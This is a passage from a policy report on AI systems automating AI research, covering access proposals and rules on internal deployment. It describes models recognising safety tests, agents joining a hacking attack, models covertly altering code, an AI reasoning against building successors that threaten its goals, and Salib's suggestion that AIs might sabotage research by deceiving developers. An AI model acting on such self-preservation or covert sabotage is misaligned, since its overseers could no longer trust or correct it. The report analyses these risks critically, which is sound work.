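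METR's outside review was quite limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, although it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk is low. The review is useful support for Anthropic's conclusion, but the reviewers checked an argument about the models without examining the models themselves.

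Anthropic also searched its records for incidents like the four in its cybersecurity tests. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, found three of the four but missed some relevant transcripts. Anthropic found the fourth incident, which dated from January, only in August, when it was collecting material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automated first stage flagged and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

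The larger search is fairly good evidence that such break-ins were rare. It is much weaker evidence about biased research, because the first stage looked for signs of internet access, and an agent can bias an experiment without going online. The seven-month delay also matters for systems that build their own successors. Anthropic released several new models between January and August, so a model that had quietly damaged its training data in January could have affected those models before anyone noticed.

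### Tests that models recognize

OpenAI has reported that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that detects a test may give the answers its evaluators want, so good results are weaker evidence of how it would act in ordinary use.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is misaligned. An aligned model passes a safety test 95% of the time, and a misaligned one passes 20% of the time if it doesn't recognize the test. By Bayes' rule, a pass cuts the chance of misalignment to about 2%. Now suppose a misaligned model recognizes the test 90% of the time and, when it does, passes as often as an aligned one. A pass now cuts the chance only to about 9%, so the developer has learned almost nothing.

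A model can suspect that it is being tested without having bad goals. An honest model may notice that a supposed company has no real customers or that a file contains invented names. Some models might even behave better in real use because they are never sure that nobody is checking. But a model that mistakes a real situation for a test could do harm it would otherwise avoid. In Anthropic's incidents, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, but its actions affected real organizations.

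Developers can respond by making tests more realistic and by monitoring what models do in real work. OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, and uses auditing agents to look for misbehavior. Monitoring real work should help, because it gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. However, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, finds that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

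### A system that refuses

A system with good values could protect people from its owners. A company leader who wanted to do something illegal with a frontier model has needed the help of many researchers, any of whom might refuse or tell someone. If AI does their work, that protection disappears unless the AI can refuse too. For example, it could refuse to falsify a safety report or to help insiders give a new model hidden loyalties.

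There is a little evidence that a model's values can have this effect. During the Hugging Face incident, at least one agent judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part. But nearly all the agents active at the height of the attack joined it. When one agent in a large group refuses, this also does little good if that agent tells nobody and the others carry on.

The harder problem is who should decide when a refusal is right. There are three obvious candidates, and none is satisfactory alone.

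If the developer decides what the system refuses to do, the system can stop a dishonest employee but not the company's leadership, which can retrain it or switch to another model. The developer may also present a rule that mainly protects its business as a safety rule. Customers were quick to suspect this when Anthropic placed hidden limits on Fable's help with AI development.

If the system decides, it is a real check on its owners because they can't easily override it, but they also can't correct it when its judgment is bad. Nobody can yet establish that a model's values are good enough for this role, and models increasingly recognize the tests that might establish it. A misaligned system could also use ethical language to justify refusing a shutdown or hiding information.

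If the law determines what the system refuses to do, neither the company nor the system makes the final decision. This works best for clear crimes. Laws differ between countries, though, and many dangerous decisions in AI research are legal. A government could also require a developer to remove refusals that limit the government itself.

Even a system with good values would make many mistakes if wrongdoing is rare. Suppose one research request in 10,000 is unlawful, and the system refuses 90% of unlawful requests but also 1% of lawful ones. For every 10,000 requests, it would make about 100 wrong refusals and 0.9 right ones, so fewer than one refusal in a hundred would be justified. At those rates, the system could reasonably stop and ask a person, but sabotaging the project or publicly accusing someone would be reckless.

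The form of a refusal matters as much as the reason for it. When a system openly declines and explains why, people can still overrule it or investigate, but they can't when it pretends to help while doing bad work, even if its motives are excellent. Lynch and colleagues' simulations included models that covertly changed code and models that coached whistleblowers. Some readers will sympathize with the coaching, but a developer that permits covert action for good causes will find it much harder to recognize covert action for bad ones.

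The best arrangement is probably a short, public list of things the system must refuse to do. The system would refuse openly, and someone outside the chain of command could review disputed cases. The developer would still write the list and train the model, so outsiders would need to check that the system in use was the one they had tested. This arrangement would provide less protection than a system that could defy its owners, but a failure in the system's values would also do less damage.

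### A system that would not want a successor

Many accounts of AI risk assume that a system able to improve itself will do so, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that "if AIs can improve themselves, they probably will." Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that this overlooks a danger to the AI. A more capable successor with different goals could compete with it for resources or destroy it, so the AI has the same reason to fear its successor that people have to fear AI.

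The argument uses three premises from the usual case that AI is dangerous to people. A system of any ability can have almost any goal, most goals give a system reasons to acquire resources and preserve itself, and it is hard to give a powerful system the goals you want. If these premises are true, they should also apply when the builder is an AI.

An AI's successor might not share its goals, even if the AI trained it with the same rewards that produced its own behavior. Salib describes an AI trained to open chests, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting all of them always helped. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected them all before opening the last chest, even though half were useless. A successor could learn a different accidental goal from the same rewards. Even an exact copy could become a rival if its goal referred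 to itself, such as maximizing its own output.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats a person designing an AI and an AI designing its successor as versions of one problem, in which an initial agent wants a far more intelligent successor to pursue the initial agent's goals reliably. This can go wrong even if the successor isn't malicious. Salib adds that the damage would be hard to reverse, because a successor with changed goals would want to keep them.

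In his account, whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the risk, and aligning a successor (giving it the intended goals). He describes six possible orders and the danger each seems to pose to people.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does | Apparent danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognize, align | Improves at first, then pauses until it can align a successor | Moderate |
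| Improve, align, recognize | Improves as far as it can | High |
| Recognize, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| Recognize, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, recognize, improve | Improves as soon as it is able to | High |
| Align, improve, recognize | Improves as soon as it is able to | High |

Salib thinks the third order is by far the most likely, because almost anyone can understand why a more powerful AI with other goals might be dangerous, while few people can advance AI research and nobody has solved alignment. He is also less worried about the high-danger orders than the table suggests, because if aligning a successor turned out to be easy, people would probably learn to align AI too.

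He predicted from this in 2024 that progress would level off for a time once AI reached roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". So far, the abilities have appeared in the order he expected. GPT-4 could already explain the danger, and later models learned to do much of the work of AI research while alignment remained unsolved. But progress has not leveled off. Models now help build their successors every day, and METR found that Anthropic's progress was speeding up.

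This exposes a gap in Salib's argument. A model can understand why a successor might threaten its goals without having any goal that makes it act on that understanding. Developers train models to be helpful, and may have produced systems that do AI research willingly because they have little attachment to their own future. The gap doesn't refute his argument, which is about systems that plan around goals of their own. He explicitly excludes simpler tools, and no model has yet clearly reached the level he had in mind.

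Developers also choose which systems to use. If one model refused to work on its successor and another agreed, the developer would use the second or retrain the first. Systems that don't mind being replaced would end up doing the research, even if most possible systems would mind.

A refusal is also worthless to the AI if someone else builds the successor anyway. Suppose an AI values a future with no successor at 1, a successor that shares its goals at 10, and any other successor at 0. If it helps with the research, it has a 5% chance of producing one that shares its goals, so helping is worth 0.5. If it refuses and the developer goes ahead without it, the chance is only 1%, which is worth 0.1. With a probability *r* that refusing stops the project, refusing is worth

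*r* + 0.1(1 − *r*)

This is more than 0.5 only if *r* is above about 44%. An AI that could stop the project should refuse, as Salib expects. But a developer with other models and human researchers can usually continue without it. In that case, the AI does better by helping and trying to influence the result. The fear of being replaced would then lead to the behavior that worries people who hold the second position.

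Salib recognizes that people might carry on, and suggests that AIs could cooperate to stop them by damaging data and computers, adding bugs to code, or producing false results that lead researchers into dead ends. He presents this as possibly good news, because it could prevent people from building something that destroys them. But the AIs would have to deceive their developers on a large scale, and developers who noticed the sabotage could not tell whether it was meant to delay a dangerous successor or to protect the AIs' own power.

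He also argues that AIs may cooperate more easily than people, because there would be few of them at first and copies could predict each other's behavior. The Hugging Face incident supports this. Hundreds of agents divided up work and made sacrifices for the group, although they sometimes came into conflict. However, they were cooperating to pass a test, not to prevent research.

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), by the economist Joshua Gans, uses economic models to argue that an AI would avoid creating a more powerful one it couldn't control. In the same model, though, the AI does activate a research AI, because it can be sure of controlling that one. A system that opposed a dangerous successor might therefore still willingly do most of the research that led to one.

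Developers therefore shouldn't count on AI to slow its own development. If a capable model openly refuses to work on its successor, they should take the refusal seriously as evidence about its goals. They also shouldn't assume a model that agrees to help has no goals of its own.

### How goals change the choice about access

If an AI system may have goals of its own, using it inside the company looks riskier than the commercial arguments suggest. A model has its widest privileges there and can work on its own successor. Internal use also begins before public release, when people have had the least time to study the model, and only employees and a few evaluators can see what it does.

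The OpenAI model that contributed most to the Hugging Face attack was internal, and OpenAI concluded that the monitoring in its public products would have identified the behavior as unsafe. Some safeguards had been deliberately removed for the test, so the attack doesn't show that all internal use is less protected. But a developer that assumes its own staff are safer than the public may apply weaker safeguards to internal use, where its models have the most power.

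Releasing a model would let many more people observe its behavior. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model does something alarming once in a million tasks. If staff give it 100,000 tasks a day, the behavior will occur about once every 10 days. If customers give it 10 million tasks a day, the behavior will occur about 10 times a day, and someone is more likely to notice and publish an example.

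But customers see only the model's answers, while the developer can also read its internal reasoning and search hundreds of millions of transcripts. Customers' tasks are also mostly unlike frontier AI research. If a model behaves badly only when it is working on its successor, people using it for other work will not discover this, however many of them there are. And if the public version is a smaller model distilled from the internal one, it may have different tendencies.

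Release also creates new risks. With more users, more people may deliberately misuse the model, and rivals who distill it may copy some of its faults along with its abilities. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can recall it if its goals turn out to be dangerous. Even careful outside testing can cause harm. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened internet access and added live monitoring.

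A misaligned model is also worth less to its developer. In the earlier comparison, a developer could use $100,000 of compute to do research worth $1,000,000 or to earn $520,000 from customers. If people have to discard or redo half the research because they can't trust it, the research is worth only $500,000, slightly less than serving customers would earn. Customers would also pay less for an untrustworthy model, so the comparison doesn't clearly favor release. But even a developer that cares only about money has a reason to find out what its model tends to do before giving it more research.

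The second position, which has the most evidence behind it, therefore supports restricting what the model can do inside the company and letting more outsiders watch it there. It gives much weaker support for selling the model, because selling it to the public wouldn't make it any safer for the company to have it write its successor's training code. The people best placed to notice a problem would still be those who could see that work.

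## Proposals on who should have access

If only one company can use the best research-automating AI, that company may gain more power than anyone else can check. If everyone can use it, so can criminals and hostile governments. Reducing one of these dangers often increases the other, and people who disagree about access mostly disagree about which danger is worse.

### How exclusive access could concentrate power

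Even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials, who can refuse unlawful orders, as a company's researchers can. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that if AI also did the work of soldiers and officials, a small group, or even one person, could seize control of a country, including an established democracy.

Automated AI research is central to their argument because it could turn a short lead into an enormous one. They cite Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI fully automates the research. In that case, a company four months ahead of its rivals would have roughly the advantage ChatGPT had over GPT-2. Its leaders could use AI to design weapons or break into military systems without hiring anyone who might warn the public.

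Stix and colleagues add that a company keeping its best systems internal could gain economic and political power before the government knew what the systems could do. They think the company's capacity for analysis and strategy could eventually rival that of sovereign states, with no democratic checks on how the company used it.

All of this requires AI far better than the systems of 2026. Three years of progress in four months is nine times the recent pace, while METR's central estimate for Anthropic was about twice its old pace. Several developers also remain close together, so each can limit what the others do. Davidson and colleagues think the risk would still be serious with several close competitors, but much higher if one project were alone at the frontier.

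### Hidden loyalties

An AI system has a hidden loyalty if it appears to serve its users or the law but secretly works for someone else. Davidson and colleagues describe how research-automating AI could spread one:

1. A chief executive with sole control of the company's AI researchers tells them to make the next model secretly loyal to the executive.
2. That model helps build and test later ones, and passes the loyalty on.
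3. The company sells a later model to the government or the armed forces, whose tests fail to find the loyalty.
4. The systems help the executive take power when an opportunity comes.

In 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very hard to do this to a prominent model without anyone noticing, because it would take a lot of technical work. But automated research would remove most of the people who might notice.

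In an experiment that Davidson and colleagues mention, every team of auditors that could see a model's training data found the aim its makers had hidden in the model. But developers guard their training data closely, and the secrecy that protects a company's lead could also keep auditors from finding a hidden loyalty.

Davidson and colleagues also recommend that armed forces buy AI from several developers. Suppose each developer's system has an independent 10% chance of a hidden loyalty. Buying from three developers instead of one cuts the chance that all of an army's systems have a hidden loyalty from 10% to 0.1%, but raises the chance that at least one does from 10% to about 27%. Buying from three therefore helps only if no single system can do serious harm before the others catch it.

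### Theft, copying and misuse

The risk of concentrated power is an argument for wider access, but wider access makes it easier for people to misuse or copy a model. Keeping a model internal doesn't remove these dangers. In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, Acharya and Delaney point out that internal systems may be well ahead of public ones in AI research, cybersecurity and biotechnology, which makes them attractive to thieves and saboteurs, including foreign governments. They think the industry's security is probably too weak to stop such attackers, and want the industry to learn from laboratories that handle nuclear and biological materials.

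METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) makes a related criticism of safety policies that concentrate on testing before release. Such tests suit products like cars, where the main risk is to the customer. But someone can steal an AI model, or misuse it inside the company, before it has any customers.

Limiting the number of insiders reduces the risk of theft but concentrates power. Suppose each person who can copy a model's parameters has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of leaking them. The chance of a leak within a year is then about 18% if 2,000 people have this access and 0.5% if only 50 do. But a chief executive can control 50 people much more easily than 2,000, and fewer people would be in a position to report wrongdoing.

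Developers can avoid part of this trade-off by letting many people use a model while very few can copy it. For versions without safeguards, Davidson and colleagues suggest having staff work through an interface that logs every request, or requiring several people to approve each use.

They oppose exclusive access, but they don't want everyone to have every capability. They would share strategic planning widely, but give cyber capabilities first to people who defend critical systems. AI research capabilities would go to employees and auditors rather than the public, with enough of them having access that nobody could build an AI with a hidden loyalty too sophisticated for others to detect.

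### Sharing internal models with rivals

The most direct way to remove the advantage of internal use would be to require developers to offer any model they use internally to researchers at rival companies. Supporters think this would weaken one of the main reasons to rush to automate AI research.

Suppose Anthropic has the best coding model and Google DeepMind has the best science model. Without the rule, Anthropic can use its coding model to speed up its own research until it has the best science model too, so DeepMind has to compete in coding to protect its lead in science. With the rule, DeepMind would build the better science model, because it could use Anthropic's coding model along with its own better data on scientific work, which it would not have to share. Each company would have a reason to let someone else pay for progress in coding and to spend its own money on advantages it could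 keep.

The rule's effect on the incentive to develop coding models depends on how much a developer can earn by selling them. Say a new coding model costs $10 billion to develop, saves its developer $6 billion in research, and wins it another $7 billion of business if no rival can use it. The developer would build it without the rule but not with it. If the developer could also earn $5 billion by selling the model to programmers, it would build it in both cases. Coding agents already bring in a lot of revenue, so supporters accept that the rule would weaken the incentive but don't think it would remove it.

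They also accept that it would probably speed up AI progress at first, because developers that had fallen behind could catch up. In the earlier example, a leader worked at twice the old pace and a follower at 1.4 times. If the follower had access to the leader's model from the start, it could make 24 months of progress in a year instead of 16.8, while the leader would not slow down until it decided to invest less. More companies would then have to agree to any slowdown. In the race model, a leader with a smaller lead also has less room for caution, although winning would be worth less to a company that had to share its models.

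Rivals who could test a model might find faults that its developer had missed, and they would have a commercial motive to look. An internal OpenAI model carried out much of the attack on Hugging Face, and safety teams at Anthropic or DeepMind might have noticed the danger if they had been able to test it.

However, internal models may not be ready for outside users. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) quotes two AI research fellows, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who say that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". A developer would have to either add safeguards before using the model itself, which would be an improvement, or give its rivals a model without them.

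A developer could also evade the rule by charging rivals prohibitively high prices or secretly serving them a weakened version, as Anthropic briefly did with Fable. Regulators could cap the price at what ordinary customers pay. Providing the access need not burden the developer much. If each of a rival's 1,000 researchers used $600 of AI a day, about what OpenAI's median researcher used in August, they would use $150 million worth in a year of 250 working days, which is less than Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter.

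Supporters say the rule could begin with American companies, which would lose some of their lead over China. Supporters expect China to join later because whoever is behind gains the most. They think inspectors would only have to check that Chinese developers were serving their internal models to American developers. This underestimates the problem, because inspectors can't confirm that a company shares every model unless they can find the ones it hasn't disclosed.

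### Doing research only with released models

Brinton would let developers use only publicly released models for their own research. He says this wouldn't slow AI down enough by itself, but thinks it is a clear rule that would do little damage to revenue and let the United States stay ahead of China. Patel proposes a stricter version as an amendment to Amodei's waiting period. No developer could use a model to build its successor until that model had been publicly available for at least 90 days.

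*Beware delaying public deployment* gives the best argument for this approach. If an AI tries to take power after its release, its goals will depend largely on the earlier system that built it. Testing the later system just before release could be too late, because it may be able to fake good behavior and companies will be under great pressure to sell it. The time to intervene is before a model starts building its successors. Public use would also help society understand how capable AI has become, and give more people the means to defend themselves or do safety research.

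Patel's rule could slow development much more than Amodei's if developers still took a long time to prepare releases. The public got a model of the Mythos class 105 days after Anthropic's staff did, so adding 90 days of public use would make the wait 195 days. If each new model made research 1.5 times as fast as the previous one did, that wait would delay progress by about 65 days per generation, or about 13 months over six generations. A 90-day wait that starts when training ends would delay it by six months over the same period. Developers would have a strong reason to prepare releases faster, so the actual delay under Patel's rule would probably be shorter.

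That incentive might also lead a company to release a model too early, because its researchers would be waiting for it. At present, a developer that does extra testing before release loses some sales, but its staff can keep using the model. Under these proposals, each extra month of testing would also set the developer's research back by about 10 days.

Releasing models sooner could also help criminals. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that delays probably reduce misuse in the short term. It says the effect over one to five years is unclear, and that delays probably do harm in the long term because society gets less practice with powerful AI. It also says Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training because the model posed little risk of a global catastrophe. But a model can do a lot of damage without causing a catastrophe. Mythos found thousands of serious software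 flaws, and it was reasonable to give defenders time to fix some of them.

According to the same essay, the biggest drawback may be that rivals would distill released models or use them to speed up their own research. It suggests that developers could block requests for help with frontier AI development, as Anthropic does. But this would defeat much of the purpose of Brinton's rule, because a company could release a model that refused to help customers with AI research and use an unrestricted version for its own research. If the law required both versions to be the same, rivals would get the full benefit of the model.

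Brinton's title, *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, also conflates two dangers. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen may be safe to use on training code, while one that sabotages training code might never harm an ordinary customer. The rule could still be worthwhile because it would let the public see what developers were using. If the employees who spoke to Mills are right, it would also have a drastic effect, since a company with a model too dangerous to release would have to stop using it to build better ones.

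In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) wants companies to release the weights of any model they offer to the public. He argues that this would slow development, presumably because companies would earn much less from models that anyone could run. But his rule exempts internal models, so it would give developers a much stronger reason to keep their best models private, which is the opposite of what Brinton and Patel want.

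### Publishing the research

The AI Futures Project wants the United States and China to make almost all frontier AI research public. Its plan, *AI 2040*, would delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports that the plan would do this by slowing research, forcing companies to be more open, and spreading power across more companies and countries.

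Under the plan, everyone could read the algorithms, code and records of experiments, but the models' parameters and much of the training data would stay in secure data centers. Chinese and American auditors would monitor the centers where companies train models and run experiments. Members of the public could buy computing time there and run their own experiments on the latest models.

The plan would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte per second to stop anyone from smuggling out a model. That rate is ample for publishing research and would slow the copying of a model, but a thief could still send out a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, in about 12 days. The limit is not enough by itself, but the plan would also put everything that left a center in a public database, so a thief would have to hide the model among ordinary research.

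Publication would remove much of the reward for risky research. For example, many researchers value being able to read a model's written reasoning. A company may still work on models that reason in an unreadable form because it fears a competitor will do so first. If everyone could see everyone else's research, the company would know whether a competitor had started, and would gain no lasting advantage from starting itself. Hidden loyalties would also be much harder to create because outsiders could inspect a model's training records.

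The main drawback is that secret projects could use the published methods. The plan's designers make a very rough guess that 67% of algorithmic advances would leak with full publication, 47% if researchers worked at secure sites that published edited reports, and 14% if the researchers could not leave or send anything out. They recommend full publication because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects. By their guesses, it would leak only about 1.4 times as much as publishing edited reports from secure sites.

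Critics object that a secret project might need little compute if researchers discovered a much more efficient way to train AI. To address this, the plan limits research on new algorithms, so that most progress comes from larger training runs, which are harder to hide. But inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden research from permitted research, much of which uses the same code. If companies had to publish every result, they might also avoid safety studies that could embarrass them.

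Some supporters of fast AI development reject the plan because they don't think superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." The bigger obstacle is political, because the leading companies would lose their most valuable secrets and the US government would have to let China see research that gives American developers their lead.

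Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, proposes more narrowly that companies publish their evidence about how dangerous their systems are. She thinks it is too early to rely on outsiders to verify safety claims, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape control. Letting more people examine the evidence could help researchers develop one. Publishing this evidence would be much easier to agree on than publishing all research, but companies would still resist when it also revealed how they made their models so capable.

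### Vetted users and finished products

Developers already restrict access to some of their riskiest models. *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (Ostrovsky, 2026) describes GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model that OpenAI initially offered only to "qualified customers" in April 2026. It was significantly better at chemistry and biology than OpenAI's public models. Stix and colleagues propose similar limits inside companies, with each person's access depending on what they need for their work and possibly on a security clearance.

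*The Glasswing Standard* proposes building on Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for vetted partners. It describes the proposal as a small speed bump before release that would give companies another reason to build good safeguards. The proposal wouldn't slow frontier development, which the paper considers an advantage for now. But if companies delay a release and keep using the model in their own research, the release gap grows. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that access for a few partners provides only a small part of the benefits of a public release.

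Under the narrowest version, a company would keep its strongest models to itself and sell outsiders only products made with them. It could then use those models to enter one industry after another, where its competitors would have nothing comparable. This version also does not address dangers inside the company.

Restrictions can also keep a model from people who would use it well. When the government put export controls on Anthropic's models in June, security leaders called for their removal because the limits put defenders at a disadvantage, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues more generally that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and more consolidated. Both objections are strongest when a company gives access to only a few organizations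 it chooses. Public criteria and an outside body to hear appeals would make favoritism harder.

Companies could also vet far more people. One suggestion is to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model a company still uses internally, to look for faults and do safety research. Human reviewers might check 0.1% of the transcripts with help from AI. If one dishonest researcher produced 50 harmful transcripts, checking a random 0.1% would have only a 5% chance of catching any of them, so nearly all the protection would have to come from automated monitoring and careful vetting.

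Even so, this seems the most promising version of restricted access. Ten thousand researchers at many institutions would be much harder to control or mislead than a company's staff, and none of them would need a copy of the model. The main difficulty would be keeping out people who secretly worked for a rival.

### A single government or international project

The last proposal would put the most capable AI in a single project run by one or more governments. Companies in the same country would no longer have to race each other, and the project could spend more on safety and protect its models better against foreign spies. A government could also stop development without negotiating with several companies.

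Davidson and colleagues recognize these benefits but recommend against such a project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. With only one project at the frontier, nobody else would have AI good enough to check its systems for hidden loyalties. The project would also have less reason to give outsiders access to its best models, because it would not be competing for customers. If the government and the army used its AI for everything, a single hidden loyalty or security flaw could affect both.

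Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, objects that most members of Congress did not know the purpose of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He thinks that a government should need an extremely good reason to keep its legislature uninformed, and that people in other countries should have a say in risks to the whole world.

A joint project could give allied countries a say in how the system is developed. Davidson and colleagues mention the Quebec Agreement, under which the United States, Britain and Canada set up a joint committee to manage the development of nuclear weapons. But committee members can supervise only work they understand, so each country would need its own experts with direct access to the system. Including allies would also do little to end the race with China, which might put even more effort into its own project if it saw the joint one as an attempt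 to gain military dominance.

If a government did create such a project, Davidson and colleagues would prefer a partnership with private companies to nationalization. They would let several companies sell access to the project's models, so that no single seller could decide who used them. They also want legislators, courts and ideally allied governments to oversee the work, and no official to be able to make the main decisions alone. These measures would restore some of the checks that competing companies now provide, but a leader with enough political support could later remove them.

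### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Race | Concentration of power | Misuse | Theft and copying | How to check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve internal models to rivals | Less reward for winning, but followers speed up | Spreads power among developers, not to the public | Somewhat more likely | Copying by rivals is easier | Find every internal model and compare it with the version rivals get |
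| Use only released models for research | Slower if release takes time, but rivals gain from each release | Lower, unless the public version is restricted | More likely at first | Distillation is easier | Find out which models staff use for research |
| Publish research under an international deal | Much less reward for racing | Much lower if publication is complete | Depends on secret projects | Methods spread, but parameters stay secure | Inspect data centers in every participating country |
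| Limit access to vetted users or sell only products | Little effect, or a larger lead for the owner | Higher, unless many independent people have access | Less likely outside the company | Harder if security is good | Check who has access and monitor what they do |
| Put AI in one government or international project | Ends the domestic race, but may intensify the foreign one | Highest without strong outside checks | Less likely by outsiders, but officials could misuse it | Harder, though a theft would be more serious | Give legislators, courts and allies their own experts and access |

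Parts of these proposals could work together. For 90 days after a new model's training ends, a law could bar the developer from using it to build its successor and require the developer to give thousands of vetted researchers access. The researchers could study a model that was still too dangerous for the public, and the developer would not have to release it early in order to use it for its own work. Safety researchers at rival companies could take part under the same monitoring, with limits on how much they used the model, so that they could test it without greatly speeding up their employers' research. The law would work only if someone outside the company knew when training had ended and which models its staff were using.

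## Rules and outside oversight for internal use

Most AI rules apply only once a company offers a model to outsiders, an approach that comes from product safety law. They can therefore miss AI that a company uses to automate research but never sells.

### Why release is a poor trigger

The US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which officials can spend up to 30 days looking for cybersecurity threats in a new model. Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* (2026) places the 30 days before public release, while BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) places them before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. But if a model never leaves the company, the period never starts, so its length makes no difference.

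Release also produces information, because customers complain about a public model, researchers test it and journalists write about it. None of this happens with an internal model. Kwon and Casper argue that regulators need information to oversee internal models, but only oversight could compel companies to provide it. Some other dangerous industries have avoided this problem. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear plants, and drug companies must send regulators their plans for a trial before it begins.

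Internal models also change in a less orderly way than public ones. Customers want a version that behaves the same for months, so companies give each public model a name, a date and a set of tests. Staff can retrain an internal model every week and connect it to other agents. If a law requires an assessment of each new model, the company has to judge when such changes make a model count as new.

### California, New York and Illinois

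California has the clearest rules on internal use. Its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts most of its duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

These developers must publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, normally every three months. A risk is catastrophic if the model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

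The summaries are confidential and leave out the underlying test results. Kwon and Casper note that California keeps no register of the developers the law covers and cannot independently verify what they report. The law also doesn't define what it means to use a model "extensively" inside the company, so a company could give a model to 200 researchers and argue that this was still a trial.

California law requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days and to state whether it involved internal use. But the law covers few incidents. Apart from certain kinds of deception by a model, an incident is critical only if someone dies or is injured, or if a catastrophic risk causes harm. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that OpenAI's hacking incident, in which about 700 agents attacked another company, did not trigger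 a duty to tell the state.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is similar but not yet in force.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |
| Risk from internal use | Confidential summaries every three months | Confidential summaries every three months |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
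| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Register of developers | No | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for some employees | No |
| Independent verification | No | No |

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), describes SB 53 as a law under which the state trusts companies to manage risks but has the power to check their claims. So far California has relied on trust much more than on checking. The report says the state still needs better evaluators, fuller information about serious incidents, and a response to possible recursive self-improvement. People who can do this work are scarce. Since contributing to the report, one person has joined the Office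 of Emergency Services, one Anthropic and one OpenAI.

California may soon go further. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In December, state lawmakers introduced bills on recursive self-improvement and independent oversight of developers (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026). The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, first due on January 1, 2027, should also give the public a little more information. It will cover incidents the state has reviewed but omit most of what the quarterly summaries contain.

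### The European Union

The EU's AI Act doesn't clearly state whether it covers internal use. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) finds several provisions that could apply to internal use. They distinguish an AI *model* from an AI *system*, which is a model together with the tools and permissions it needs to act.

| Provision | What it covers | How it could reach internal use |
|---|---|---|
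| Article 2(1)(a) | Companies that put an AI system into service in the EU | The definition includes supplying a system "for own use" |
| Article 2(1)(b) | Organizations and people in the EU who use an AI system | Staff in a Dublin office use an internal agent |
| Article 2(1)(c) | Foreign companies whose system's output is used in the EU | An agent in California sends research results to Dublin |
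| Recital 97 | A company's own model, once it is part of a system in service | The Act then treats the model as if it were on the market |

The recital matters because the Act's rules for general-purpose models otherwise apply only when a company places a model "on the market". A developer could argue that an unsold model isn't on any market, and that the Act's definition excludes models used for research before they are placed on one. Pistillo answers that an internal model needs access to code, chips and other tools to do useful research, and that this access makes it part of a system, so the recital applies.

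But the same recital exempts a model that a company uses in purely internal processes, if those processes aren't essential for providing a product to others and don't affect people's rights. Writing the training code for next year's product looks fairly essential to providing it. A company could argue that using the model wasn't essential, because its engineers would have written the code anyway.

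Lawyers can also disagree about whether an automated AI researcher falls under Article 2(6), which exempts systems developed and used for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo thinks it usually wouldn't, because the Act treats research aimed at a product differently from scientific research. To separate the two, he borrows from EU chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study the flaw would be science, while making a company's training runs more efficient would be product development. The distinction is sensible, but courts don't have to accept it, and there is no obvious equivalent of the one-tonne limit for code.

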